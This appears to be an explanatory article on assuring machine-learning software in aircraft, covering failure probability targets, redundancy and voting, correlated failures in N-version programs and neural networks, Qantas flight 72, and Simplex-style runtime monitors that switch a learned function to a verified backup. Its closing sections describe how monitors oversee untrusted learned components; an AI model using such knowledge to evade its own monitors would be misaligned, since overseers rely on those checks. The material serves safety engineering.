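# Redundancy, safe default modes and frozen models as safeguards for AI in aircraft

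## How aircraft systems are shown to be safe, and what learned software changes

In machine learning, a computer adjusts a program's numerical parameters until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. Aircraft makers want to use it for tasks that engineers struggle to write down as rules, such as spotting a runway through haze, and to replace slow calculations with small trained programs. But the trained programs are sometimes wrong, and a person reading their parameters can learn almost nothing about when errors will occur.

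Designers have three main ways to limit the harm. The first is redundancy, in which independent systems perform the same function. For example, an aircraft whose camera software estimates its position on the approach also carries a radio receiver that estimates the same position, and a computer compares the two. The second is a safe default, a state or manoeuvre to which the aircraft reverts when it cannot rely on a function. If the camera and receiver disagree close to the ground, the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs. The third is freezing the trained program before take-off, so that the software in flight is identical to the software that engineers tested. If engineers want to improve it with recordings from a flight, they do so on the ground and analyse the safety of the new version before it flies.

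Regulators judge these safeguards by a method they developed decades ago for conventional equipment, and much of the trouble with learned software is that it fits that method badly.

### Failure classes and probability targets

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the current American guidance for large aeroplanes. Its failure classes and probability terms match those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Analysts start with a failure's effect on the aircraft and the people in it, then work back to the parts. They consider the phase of flight and the weather, since losing a height reading has different effects in cruise and just above a runway. They then assign each "failure condition" to a class, which determines how rare the condition must be.

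| Class | Effect | Upper limit, average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; the crew copes easily | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; a crew too stretched to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ |
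| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

Failures with no effect on safety carry no target, and for minor ones the FAA asks for no calculation.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the 1960s, when the British regulators who certified Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave all systems together a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking every hazard against a shared budget proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The number is an allowance for a single failure condition, and the FAA warns that it is not an accident-rate goal. The FAA also warns that a calculation that reaches 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates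 that the failure can happen.

In addition to the numerical limits, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. Designers must assume that any one element can fail on any flight. The exceptions are narrow, chiefly failures that any experienced person would agree will not occur. The FAA also treats a set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent of one another. Two computers may therefore count as one if they share a power supply, a faulty sensor or a mistaken requirement.

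Independence matters because the safety calculation assumes it. Suppose a function fails once in a million hours, and its backup is broken without anyone knowing a thousandth of the time. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. But if whatever stops the function also stops the backup, the chance can be as high as 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times higher, and the error doesn't show up in the calculation.

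### Why software gets a level instead of a failure rate

Engineers can measure how often pumps of a given type wear out and break, but software does not wear out. A flaw in a program is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the inputs trigger it. The FAA calls a mistake in requirements, design or implementation an "error" and distinguishes it from a failure, which an error may cause.

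Flying the software and counting failures cannot practically show that it is safe enough, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failure, the best estimate is an even chance that it will run for the same number again. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take around a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running in parallel, it would take more than a century. The tests would also have to reproduce real operating conditions in their real proportions, and future conditions would have to resemble past ones.

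Regulators therefore ask how the software was developed. Development assurance is the planned work by which a developer shows, to an adequate level of confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. How strict this work must be depends on how severe the effects of a failure would be. Level A applies to catastrophic effects, B to hazardous, C to major, D to minor and E to no effect. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a practice in which a function must meet two separate requirements, a failure rate and an assurance level, with the assurance level intended to address systematic errors. The level required also depends on the kind of aircraft. For a small drone, the FAA considers that level D may be enough even for a system that could cause loss of control.

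There is a decent argument, though not a measurement, that rigorous development makes software failures rare in flight. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that good development makes engineers 95% confident that a program contains no faults. Given that confidence, a fault-free run supports the expectation of another ten times as long. Ten thousand hours of fault-free testing can then justify the first hundred thousand hours of service, and each year of fault-free service helps to justify the next. They concede to the safety engineer Philip Koopman that early passengers carry more of the risk. The argument depends on the initial confidence, which comes from people who have examined the design and understood it.

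### What a neural network breaks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a value on. Training sets the weights, and even a modest network has thousands of them.

In a conventional project, engineers break a requirement on the aircraft into requirements on a system, then on a piece of equipment, then on its software, until they reach lines of code. At each step they can explain why the lower requirement follows from the higher one, so a reviewer can find out what any line is for. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), training breaks these links. No designer derived the weights from a higher requirement, and nobody can trace them back to one. Engineers can still show that the onboard computer faithfully runs the trained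 network, which the FAA regards as entirely traditional work, but this does not establish that the network is the right one.

Even the traditional part needs some care. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, note that developers train on powerful machines and then move the result to limited avionics hardware, which can introduce small discrepancies.

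They also explain why code coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly tests have exercised a program, is of little use for neural networks. An ordinary program has many branches, such as doing one thing if the landing gear is down and another if it is not. If no test has gone down a branch, the coverage figure shows the gap, and engineers write the missing test or ask why the code exists. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage even if the network would misread every other image.

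Failure analysis is the third practice that learned software weakens. For a conventional part, analysts list the ways it can fail and trace each one to its effect on the aircraft. The FAA accepts that anomalous behaviour in a learned function may be impossible to identify. It suggests heavy stress testing of the network, followed by tests of the system and the whole aircraft. This will find faults, but by Bloomfield and Rushby's arithmetic, it becomes impractical long before it reaches the rarer failure classes.

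A learned function therefore lacks both kinds of evidence that a certifier expects. The established process for assigning an assurance level does not apply as it stands, and Fenn and colleagues knew in 2023 of no broadly accepted way to calculate a failure rate instead. They mention one team that claimed in 2020 to have done so for an aviation application but did not make the explanation of its method public. In their assessment, a network working alone might be acceptable for a function with minimal safety requirements but is unlikely to be acceptable for one with stricter requirements.

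Regulators have so far taken a similar approach. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first refuse machine learning in items at levels A and B, and that a joint American and European standard, still a draft when they wrote, was limited to levels C and D. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still recommends new standards and certification processes for AI.

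There are two main approaches to assuring learned software. EASA is developing "learning assurance", which extends conventional assurance to the training data and training process, and which it hopes will justify confidence in the network itself. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers cannot yet understand a network well enough for that. They prefer to trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can assure by conventional means. They accept that real designs will mix the two approaches, because a guard that has to perceive the outside world may also need machine learning. Redundancy and safe defaults belong mainly to the second approach. Freezing the model supports both, because the evidence from training and the design of a guard lose most of their value if the network changes afterwards.

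### The operational design domain

Engineers who cannot explain a network part by part can still state the conditions in which they intend it to work, called the operational design domain. For a camera that finds runways, the domain might specify daylight, a minimum visibility, paved runways within certain widths and a range of approach angles. Developers can then decide what data to collect and test on, and a monitor can check whether conditions are inside the domain. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, in meetings with industry, has called a model's output inside the domain its "intended behaviour" and output outside it "unintended". The FAA also expects the data to cover the whole domain of valid inputs.

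How well this works depends on the job. Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, deliberately took an easy case to the FAA. Its compact network recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a calculation that needs more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is assigned level D. Collins submitted a description of the network and its domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results, and it agreed with the FAA on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. In a case like this, the older algorithm can also supply a reference answer to test against.

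For a camera, a description such as "light rain at dusk" does not define a set of images, and two scenes that both fit it can differ in ways that nobody thought to list. The FAA treats it as an open research question whether a designer can describe the operating environment adequately.

A network can also make errors inside a well-defined domain. It can misjudge the position of an ordinary runway even when operating well within its stated conditions. The FAA has a separate measure for this, "expected error", a statistical figure that can indicate how large the errors tend to be, but not which landing approach will produce a bad one.

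### Three kinds of fault

Random hardware faults, such as a memory chip losing a bit or a connector corroding, are a long-familiar problem, and engineers can estimate their rates from experience. Two identical computers seldom fail in the same hour, so even an identical backup gives good protection. A faulty channel often stops responding or disagrees with the other, and the aircraft can then disconnect it or switch to the safe default mode. Freezing the model helps only a little, by giving the computer a fixed reference against which to check the stored weights.

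Redundancy is less effective against design errors. If a programmer confused feet with metres, or a contractor labelled taxiways as runways in the training images, every copy has the same flaw, so they all go wrong together and still agree with each other. Only a channel built differently might disagree. Freezing preserves the error but also makes it repeatable, which makes it easier to find from the recordings and correct in the next version.

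A learned model can also give a wrong output while working exactly as built, with no broken part and no engineering mistake that a reviewer could identify. For example, the network might mistake a taxiway for the runway on a wet evening. Fenn and colleagues prefer the term "channel error" to "channel failure" here, because "failure" suggests that a component can detect that it has stopped working, and they found little evidence that learned functions can diagnose themselves. An identical copy of the network will return the same wrong answer, and a safe default is useful only if something outside the network detects the problem in time to trigger it.

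Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst recent failures in complex systems came from unforeseen interactions among components that each met their requirements, or from such interactions combined with a broken part. Their examples include the loss of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 accidents involving the MCAS flight-control function. After such an accident, engineers can check the requirements for omissions, but they can't check a neural network's weights in the same way.

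Freezing a model does not make these wrong outputs rarer, but it means that an error rate measured before the flight still applies in the air, provided that conditions have not changed. This is a large part of why the FAA separates "learned AI", which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing.

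## Redundant channels, and when they fail together

Airliners have depended on redundancy since the three-engined aircraft of the 1920s. A second channel can expose an error in the first only if it does not make the same error, so the benefit of redundancy depends largely on how differently designers build the channels and how they combine the outputs.

### Comparing, voting and pairing

In duplex comparison, two channels calculate the same output, and a comparator disconnects both if their results differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set delay. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), give the slat and flap computers of the Airbus A310 as an example. Two different programs ran on separate microprocessors, and the system was disconnected if they kept disagreeing, because the crew had backup procedures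 for flying on and landing. Swedish State Railways used a similar scheme around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the signals red.

A comparator cannot identify which channel is wrong, so a duplex system shuts down when its two channels disagree. It gives fewer wrong outputs than a single channel but loses the function more often. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, the function stops about twice in that time. If one channel plainly goes dead, the other can continue alone, but nothing then checks its output.

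Choosing the threshold takes some judgement, because two healthy channels seldom give exactly the same number. Sensors are noisy, and computers sample them at slightly different moments. The threshold has to be wide enough to avoid disconnecting healthy equipment, but widening it lets more small errors through. The delay filters out harmless glitches, but it also leaves a channel with a real error in control until the delay ends.

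Two-out-of-three voting adds a third channel. If the output is a yes or no, the voter takes the majority. If it is a number, the voter can take the middle value, which a single wrong channel cannot push outside the range of the two healthy ones. When one channel fails, the function continues without a break, and the voter usually disconnects the channel that disagrees, leaving a duplex pair. When two channels fail together, they outvote the healthy one if their wrong answers match, but if the answers differ there is no majority and the voter can at least declare a failure.

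In a command/monitor pair, one computer drives the control surface while a second calculates the same command and holds only a switch. If they disagree, the second computer cuts off the first, and another pair takes over. Two pairs survive any first failure without a voter, but they need four computers instead of three. Fenn and colleagues describe the basic pattern as a protection mainly against wrong outputs, which assumes that losing the function matters less. (The monitor can also be much simpler than the channel it watches, an option that suits learned functions.)

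| Arrangement | One channel gives a wrong output | A second channel then fails | All channels give the same wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels compared | Comparator stops the function | Function has already stopped | No difference to detect |
| Three channels, majority vote | Voter rejects it; function continues | Remaining two disagree; function stops | No difference to detect |
| Two command/monitor pairs | Pair shuts down; the other takes over | Function stops if the failure is in the active pair | No difference to detect |

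### The Boeing 777's flight computers

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each of which is a channel with its own internal redundancy. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, each computer contains three "lanes", and each lane has its own power supply and data bus connection and a different set of microprocessors. All nine lanes perform identical calculations. If one lane fails, only that lane shuts down, and its computer runs normally on the other two. A second failure in the same computer shuts that computer down, which is sensible because the last lane would have nothing to check it.

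The aircraft has enough spare capacity for airlines to postpone repairs. It can fly indefinitely with one of its nine lanes failed, for some days with two failed in different computers, and for a short period with a whole computer out of action. A safety calculation for such an aircraft has to include flights that begin with some of the redundancy already lost.

The lanes in each computer use different microprocessors because chips can have design errors too. If one make of processor gets a certain multiplication wrong, the error affects one lane in each computer, and the other two lanes produce a different result. Yeh's patent application *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems*, filed in 2003, describes a related design with two lanes per computer. The lanes use different processors and compilers, the programs that translate source code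 into a processor's instructions. Yeh calls the result "fail-passive to generic errors", meaning that a flaw common to every copy of a part makes the computer drop out instead of sending a wrong command.

The nine lanes use dissimilar hardware but share the same requirements. If engineers specify the wrong response to a gust, all nine will calculate the same wrong response. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that software met its safety requirements. They trace all software-related accidents in these aircraft to the requirements or to the analysis behind them. This record may partly reflect how well dissimilar hardware and careful coding have worked, but it suggests that the errors still causing accidents are ones that different processors cannot catch.

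### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose each channel has a probability *p* = 10⁻⁴ of failing in an hour. A two-out-of-three system fails when any two channels fail. There are three possible pairs, and if failures are independent, each pair fails with probability *p*², so the system fails with probability of about 3*p*², or 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. (The exact formula is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which corrects for counting the case of three failures more than once.) With voting, the system is more than 3,000 times less likely to fail in an hour than a single channel.

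Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all three. These events occur at a rate of 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶, per hour, and voting does not protect against them. The remaining 99% of failures contribute 3 × (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)², or about 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, per hour. The system now fails at about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the common cause accounts for 97% of that. The design previously met the FAA's limit for hazardous failure conditions, but now it meets only the limit for major ones.

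Adding channels would not fix this. With five channels and a majority of three, the independent part drops to about 10⁻¹¹, but the total stays at 10⁻⁶. Making each channel ten times as reliable cuts the independent part a hundredfold but the common part only tenfold, if its share stays at 1%. To get below the 10⁻⁷ limit for hazardous failures with the original channels, designers would have to cut the common share from 1% to about 0.07%.

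The common part equals the independent part when the shared fraction of failures is 3*p*, here three in 10,000. The more reliable the channels, the smaller the shared fraction needed for the common part to dominate. The figures also assume a one-hour flight that begins with every channel working. On a ten-hour flight without repairs, the independent part averages 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, because there is more time for a second channel to fail after the first.

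Many of the causes that make redundant channels fail together are physical. In *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, McCormick, Graydon and colleagues mention an airliner whose four generator controls sat close together below a galley. A sink overflowed and ruined all four. They also cite contaminated fuel, which stops the engines however many there are, and an engine that burst and disabled every hydraulic system the flight controls relied on. Engineers can look for such causes on a drawing of the aircraft, then separate the components or reroute the pipes. A mistake that two programmers are both likely to make is much harder to find.

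### Twenty-seven programs, one million tests

In N-version programming, several people or teams write programs from the same specification without consulting each other. The programs run in parallel and a voter takes the majority result. Advocates expected the programmers to make different mistakes, so that the programs would rarely fail on the same input. Some argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and one suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

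Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine the same specification and told them not to discuss it. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student received 15 sample cases for debugging, and each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random cases. Nine programs from Virginia and 18 from Irvine entered the experiment.

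The researchers ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th, which had already been through several million tests. Each case required 241 true-or-false results, and any discrepancy counted as a failure. If an unusual radar event occurred every ten minutes, a million cases would represent about 20 years of service.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 shared failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

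Some pairs of programs offered almost no protection against each other's failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of the same inputs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer, when testing whether three points lie on a line, forgot one of the two possible arrangements. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several errors that also appeared in other people's programs. About half of the faults found involved two or more programs.

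Most of the published criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They said the experiment had tested a casual classroom process instead of proper N-version programming, because the problem was small, the acceptance tests were few, and the programmers followed no common development standard. In UCLA's own study of six programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

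Nearly five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any comparable study that had published a rate. Their programs averaged 0.0007 failures per case, compared with 0.006 in a NASA study of 20 programs and 0.27 in an earlier UCLA study, although the UCLA cases may have been deliberately hard. They also found no sign that the six-program study had tested independence. It had counted identical faults, but failures on the same input are what defeat a voter, and faults in unrelated parts of two programs can cause such failures. UCLA's 64-page specification had also prescribed the algorithms, which left its programmers little room to differ.

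The best evidence in the reply is the NASA study, which used a development method close to UCLA's and had Kelly on its team. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. The critics' other conjecture, that a stricter process would reduce shared errors, was still untested at the time. Knight and Leveson accepted that their procedures fell short of what life-critical software needs, and they limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested.

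Joseph also objected to the definition of failure, arguing that a voted system gives a wrong result only if the faulty versions produce similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed, and that otherwise one could make any program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time. Which definition is useful depends on the function. If a landing aid stops producing output early enough, the crew has time to climb away, but a fly-by-wire aircraft cannot do without its flight controls.

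Dissimilar software is still useful. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated the average failure rate with voting across every possible group of three of the 27 programs. It was 0.0000367, 19 times lower than the 0.000698 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, it would have been more than 600 times lower. The voted system failed about 5% as often as a single program, so the 1% common share in the worked example was, if anything, optimistic.

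Littlewood and colleagues repeated the calculation for the NASA programs, which NASA had run in six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. In the two conditions where programs failed most often, voting reduced failures by factors of 12 and 64, close to what the formula 3*p*² predicts. In the other four, a single program failed on fewer than one input in 2,000, and voting reduced failures by a factor of between two and five, where the formula predicts between 700 and 9,000. Voting therefore helped less when the programs were more reliable. The 27 programs mostly showed the opposite trend. When Littlewood and colleagues left out the worst programs one by one, to imitate a better development process, the improvement from voting fell from 19 times to seven and then rose unevenly to as much as 92. They acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to measure such a trend, and they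 conclude that it is very difficult to tell in advance whether voting will help more or less as programs become more reliable in a particular case. This uncertainty is a problem for aircraft designers because they need voting to work best where failures are already rare.

More testing cannot settle whether a particular aircraft's redundant channels fail independently. Butler and Finelli show in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates required of life-critical software, for much the same reason that they cannot establish those rates for a single program. They also find the subjective arguments for independence too weak for engineers to adopt it as an axiom.

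Cost used to limit this approach, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models write them cheaply. But versions from one language model have, in a sense, a single author, unlike the students' programs, so an engineer should expect them to share at least some mistakes.

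### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending brief false values. These units supply measurements such as speed and attitude to the rest of the aircraft. The other two worked normally throughout the flight. Two minutes after the false values began, the flight control computers commanded the nose down for less than two seconds, which threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. A milder pitch-down followed within three minutes, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

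The final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), *In-flight upset* (2011), attributes the pitch-downs to false readings of angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A high angle can mean the wing is about to stall, in which case lowering the nose is the right response.

The flight control computers received three readings of this angle and compared them. When all three agreed, the computers used the average of the first and second. When the first or second differed too much from the others, the computers ignored the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The ATSB calls this method generally very effective. It handled isolated spikes but failed when a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired.

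The aircraft had two good sensors at every moment, and a simple middle-value vote would have rejected each spike. The logic that combined the sensor readings failed to use this redundancy. The computers shared that logic, so comparing one with another could not reveal the error. McCormick and colleagues warn that an error in voting or fault management can bring down computers that are supposed to be independent.

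The faulty unit also marked its incorrect angle-of-attack readings as valid. Its processor sometimes attached the label for one measurement to the value of another, and the built-in tests did not check for this. Investigators could not establish what triggered the fault, which had appeared three times in 128 million hours of operation of that type of unit.

Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations during the development of the flight control system did not reveal the weakness in the algorithm. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm, even though the design had met its numerical target. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous, which set the limit at 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and one such event in more than 28 million flight hours is a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

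This case is relevant to designers who want to combine the outputs of neural networks, because networks also produce wrong values that look valid, and their errors need not be isolated. A camera on approach sends many images per second of nearly the same scene. If sun glare on a wet surface causes the network to make an error on one image, it will probably cause another error on the next, and a filter that assumes brief, isolated errors will not help.

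### Whether several neural networks count as redundancy

Imagine that a team trains many networks to find runways, using the same method and data but a different "seed" each time. The seed is the number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples. For any image *x*, let θ(*x*) be the fraction of these networks that misread it. The chance that one network errs on a random image is the average of θ. The chance that two networks both err is the average of θ², which is equal to

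(average of θ)² + (variance of θ).

If the channels failed independently, the first term alone would apply. The second term is zero only if every image is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee worked this out for conventional programs in 1985, and Knight and Leveson cite their finding that even small probabilities of correlated failure remove much of the benefit of using multiple versions.

Suppose each network misreads 1% of images. If all images are equally difficult, two networks err together on 0.01% of them. Now suppose that no network misreads the easiest 98% of images, and each misreads half of the remaining 2%. Each network's error rate is still 1%, but two networks now err together on 0.5% of images, 50 times as often. A majority vote among three networks is wrong on half the difficult images, or 1% of the total, which is no better than one network. If each network misread most of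 the difficult images, voting would increase the error rate.

The networks in this example are independent in the everyday sense that none was copied from another. They err together because the same images are difficult for all of them. If the second network comes from a different method, the chance of a joint error is the product of the two error rates plus the covariance of the two difficulty functions. The covariance is small if the images that are difficult for each method are unrelated, and negative if one method tends to do well where the other does badly. Designers should therefore look for channels that tend to fail on different inputs.

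Identical copies of a network have the same weaknesses, so they protect only against hardware faults. Giving each copy its own camera helps slightly, because small changes in an image can abruptly change a network's output. Two copies may then disagree about a borderline scene, but not about one that the network consistently misreads.

Training a network with a different random seed changes which borderline images it gets wrong, but does not fix gaps or errors in the training data, such as a lack of images of snow-covered runways.

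Networks with different architectures, meaning different arrangements of layers and connections, may rely on different features of an image. However, Bloomfield and Rushby point to research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misread them, and report that some of these alterations disrupt any image classifier. This indicates that networks with different designs can share weaknesses, but because the alterations were deliberate, it doesn't show how often such networks would fail together in ordinary flight.

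Separate training data should help more, because they can remove a gap or a labelling error from one of the channels. But two datasets can still share errors and gaps. Developers need so many images that they often have another AI system label them, and if two contractors use the same labelling system, its mistakes will enter both sets of training data. Two teams working from the same description of the operational design domain will also tend to leave out the same things. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving taxi that encountered a pedestrian thrown into its path by another collision, and doubt that any test set would have included this. They add that such cases do not become scarce as developers work through them, because there is always a long tail of other rare situations.

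Different types of sensors make errors for different physical reasons. Fog that hides a runway from a camera has little effect on a radio signal, and a reflection that distorts the radio signal does not appear in the image. The covariance between the two channels' errors should therefore be much lower than between those of two networks that share a camera. But somebody still has to design the logic that combines the channels, and mistakes in that logic can contribute to deaths, as in the collision between an Uber self-driving car and a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018.

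The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Radar detected the woman, who was walking with a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar classification then changed repeatedly between "other", vehicle, bicycle and unknown. The software switched priority from one sensor to another and never established where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a particularly poor method of combining sensors. Better methods have replaced it, but they say nobody knows how to assure those either.

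They also suggest giving the second channel a simpler task. The main system in a car has to distinguish a cyclist from a parked van to predict what each will do, while a safety system can treat both as obstacles and keep well clear. The two channels then have different requirements, whereas the 777's nine lanes all have the same ones. But because the channels represent the world differently, they will sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong, which causes false alarms.

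A learned channel paired with a conventional one is the most dissimilar of these arrangements. A radio receiver that calculates position by known equations has no training data to share with a camera network, and engineers can trace its code to its requirements. The two channels still share mostly ordinary equipment and data, such as the power supply, the clock and the stored runway coordinates, which conventional analysis can find. If both channels use the same wrong runway coordinates, they may agree on the wrong position. With only two channels, the system can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which channel is wrong.

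Agreement between learned channels can be misleading, because correlated errors also make channels agree. Suppose that two networks estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 1.4 metres. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is only 0.6 metres. The correlated pair agrees more closely even though neither network is more accurate, so a comparator will raise fewer alarms and the system will look better than it is.

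Averaging has the same limit. If the networks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of three networks has a typical error of 0.82 metres, compared with 0.58 metres if the errors were independent. Adding more networks cannot bring it below 0.71 metres.

Developers can use Knight and Leveson's method for programs to measure how often two networks err together. They run both networks on a large set of labelled images and count the joint errors. If each network errs on 1% of 100,000 images, about ten joint errors would be expected if the errors were independent, and 500 would be clear evidence that they are not. The labels must come from a source other than the networks, such as a precise survey. Knight and Leveson criticised two earlier experiments that treated agreement between programs as proof that the output was correct, because that misses any wrong answer the programs share.

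Such a test works well for detecting dependence between the channels' errors, but not for proving that they are independent. To claim with 95% confidence that joint errors occur on fewer than one image in a million, developers would need to test about three million independent images and find no joint errors. A thousand frames from one approach do not count as a thousand independent images, because they all show the same runway in the same light.

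Bloomfield and Rushby accept that groups of different networks are generally more reliable than their individual members, and they cite evidence for this in perception systems. They object to multiplying the error rates, which would count two networks that each fail once in 10,000 uses as a system that fails once in 100 million. They think tests can justify modest confidence that the networks fail independently, so they use diverse networks only to reduce how often a conventionally engineered backup has to intervene. This is valuable because such a backup tends to act abruptly, but the safety claim depends on the backup.

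## Monitors that take control from a learned function

A conventionally engineered backup protects an aircraft only if a monitor gives it control while it can still recover the aircraft. The monitor must detect trouble without relying on the learned function. Engineers can calculate how early the monitor has to act, but detecting trouble is harder, particularly when the learned function interprets camera images.

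### From Simplex to an aviation standard

*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed for control systems in 1998 and Lui Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that engineers cannot guarantee, a simple one that they can, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers try new, complicated controllers on safety-critical systems.

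Runtime assurance extends this arrangement to any function that engineers cannot assure during design, including a neural network that reads images. The main aviation standard on the subject is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the second edition of a 2017 document. The committee wrote it for drones but accepts that parts may suit crewed aircraft.

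In this standard, the learned function sends its output to a switch, which normally passes it on. A monitor continually evaluates the function, the aircraft or both. When it detects misbehaviour, it uses the switch to transfer control to a backup function. An input manager checks the data that the monitor and backup use. Engineers must assure the switch, monitor, backup and input manager to the level that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, but the learned function can remain unassured.

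A monitor with wrong data can fail together with the function it guards, so the input manager checks the data by comparing independently measured quantities, using a known model of how they behave. If a satellite receiver shows a sudden 200-metre jump sideways while the accelerometers register nothing, at least one of the two measurements is wrong. When the monitor examines the learned function's output directly, that output also goes through the input manager.

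A control network that responds too late can do as much harm as one that responds wrongly. Nesti and colleagues note that graphics processors shorten a network's average response time but make its delays highly variable. They therefore run the network in one isolated part of a chip and the monitor and backup in another. Neither a missed deadline nor an attacker who gets into the network's operating system can then stop the monitor from switching to the backup. They tested this on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and the backup handled the learned component's unsafe behaviour in both.

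Nagarajan and colleagues require that, at every point where the learned function may operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. If a drone's backup autopilot cannot cope with strong crosswinds, the designers have to improve the backup or forbid flight in such winds, even if the learned function handles them well.

Because the safety argument depends on the other components, ASTM intends developers to be able to upgrade the learned function after certification with few changes to the approval. Researchers still propose this design after several generations of machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models, places a Simplex-style monitor and a verified safe controller between the model and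 the machine.

### When to switch

The safe set, *S*, contains every state in which the aircraft is within its limits. A state includes speed and attitude as well as position. A monitor needs a stricter test than whether the aircraft is in *S*, because an aircraft diving towards a height limit remains in *S* until it breaks the limit. Engineers therefore define a smaller set, *R*, of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the aircraft inside *S* from then on if it takes control immediately.

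In practice the backup cannot take control immediately. Suppose the monitor checks the state every *T* seconds, and the backup takes effect *τ* seconds after an alarm. If the monitor leaves the learned function in charge at one check, the backup cannot take over until *T* + *τ* seconds later. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup unless every state the aircraft could reach in that time lies in *R*, whatever the learned function commands. If the aircraft starts in a state that passes this test, and the monitor repeats the test at every check, the aircraft will still be in *R* when the backup takes over. The argument requires no knowledge of how the learned function works.

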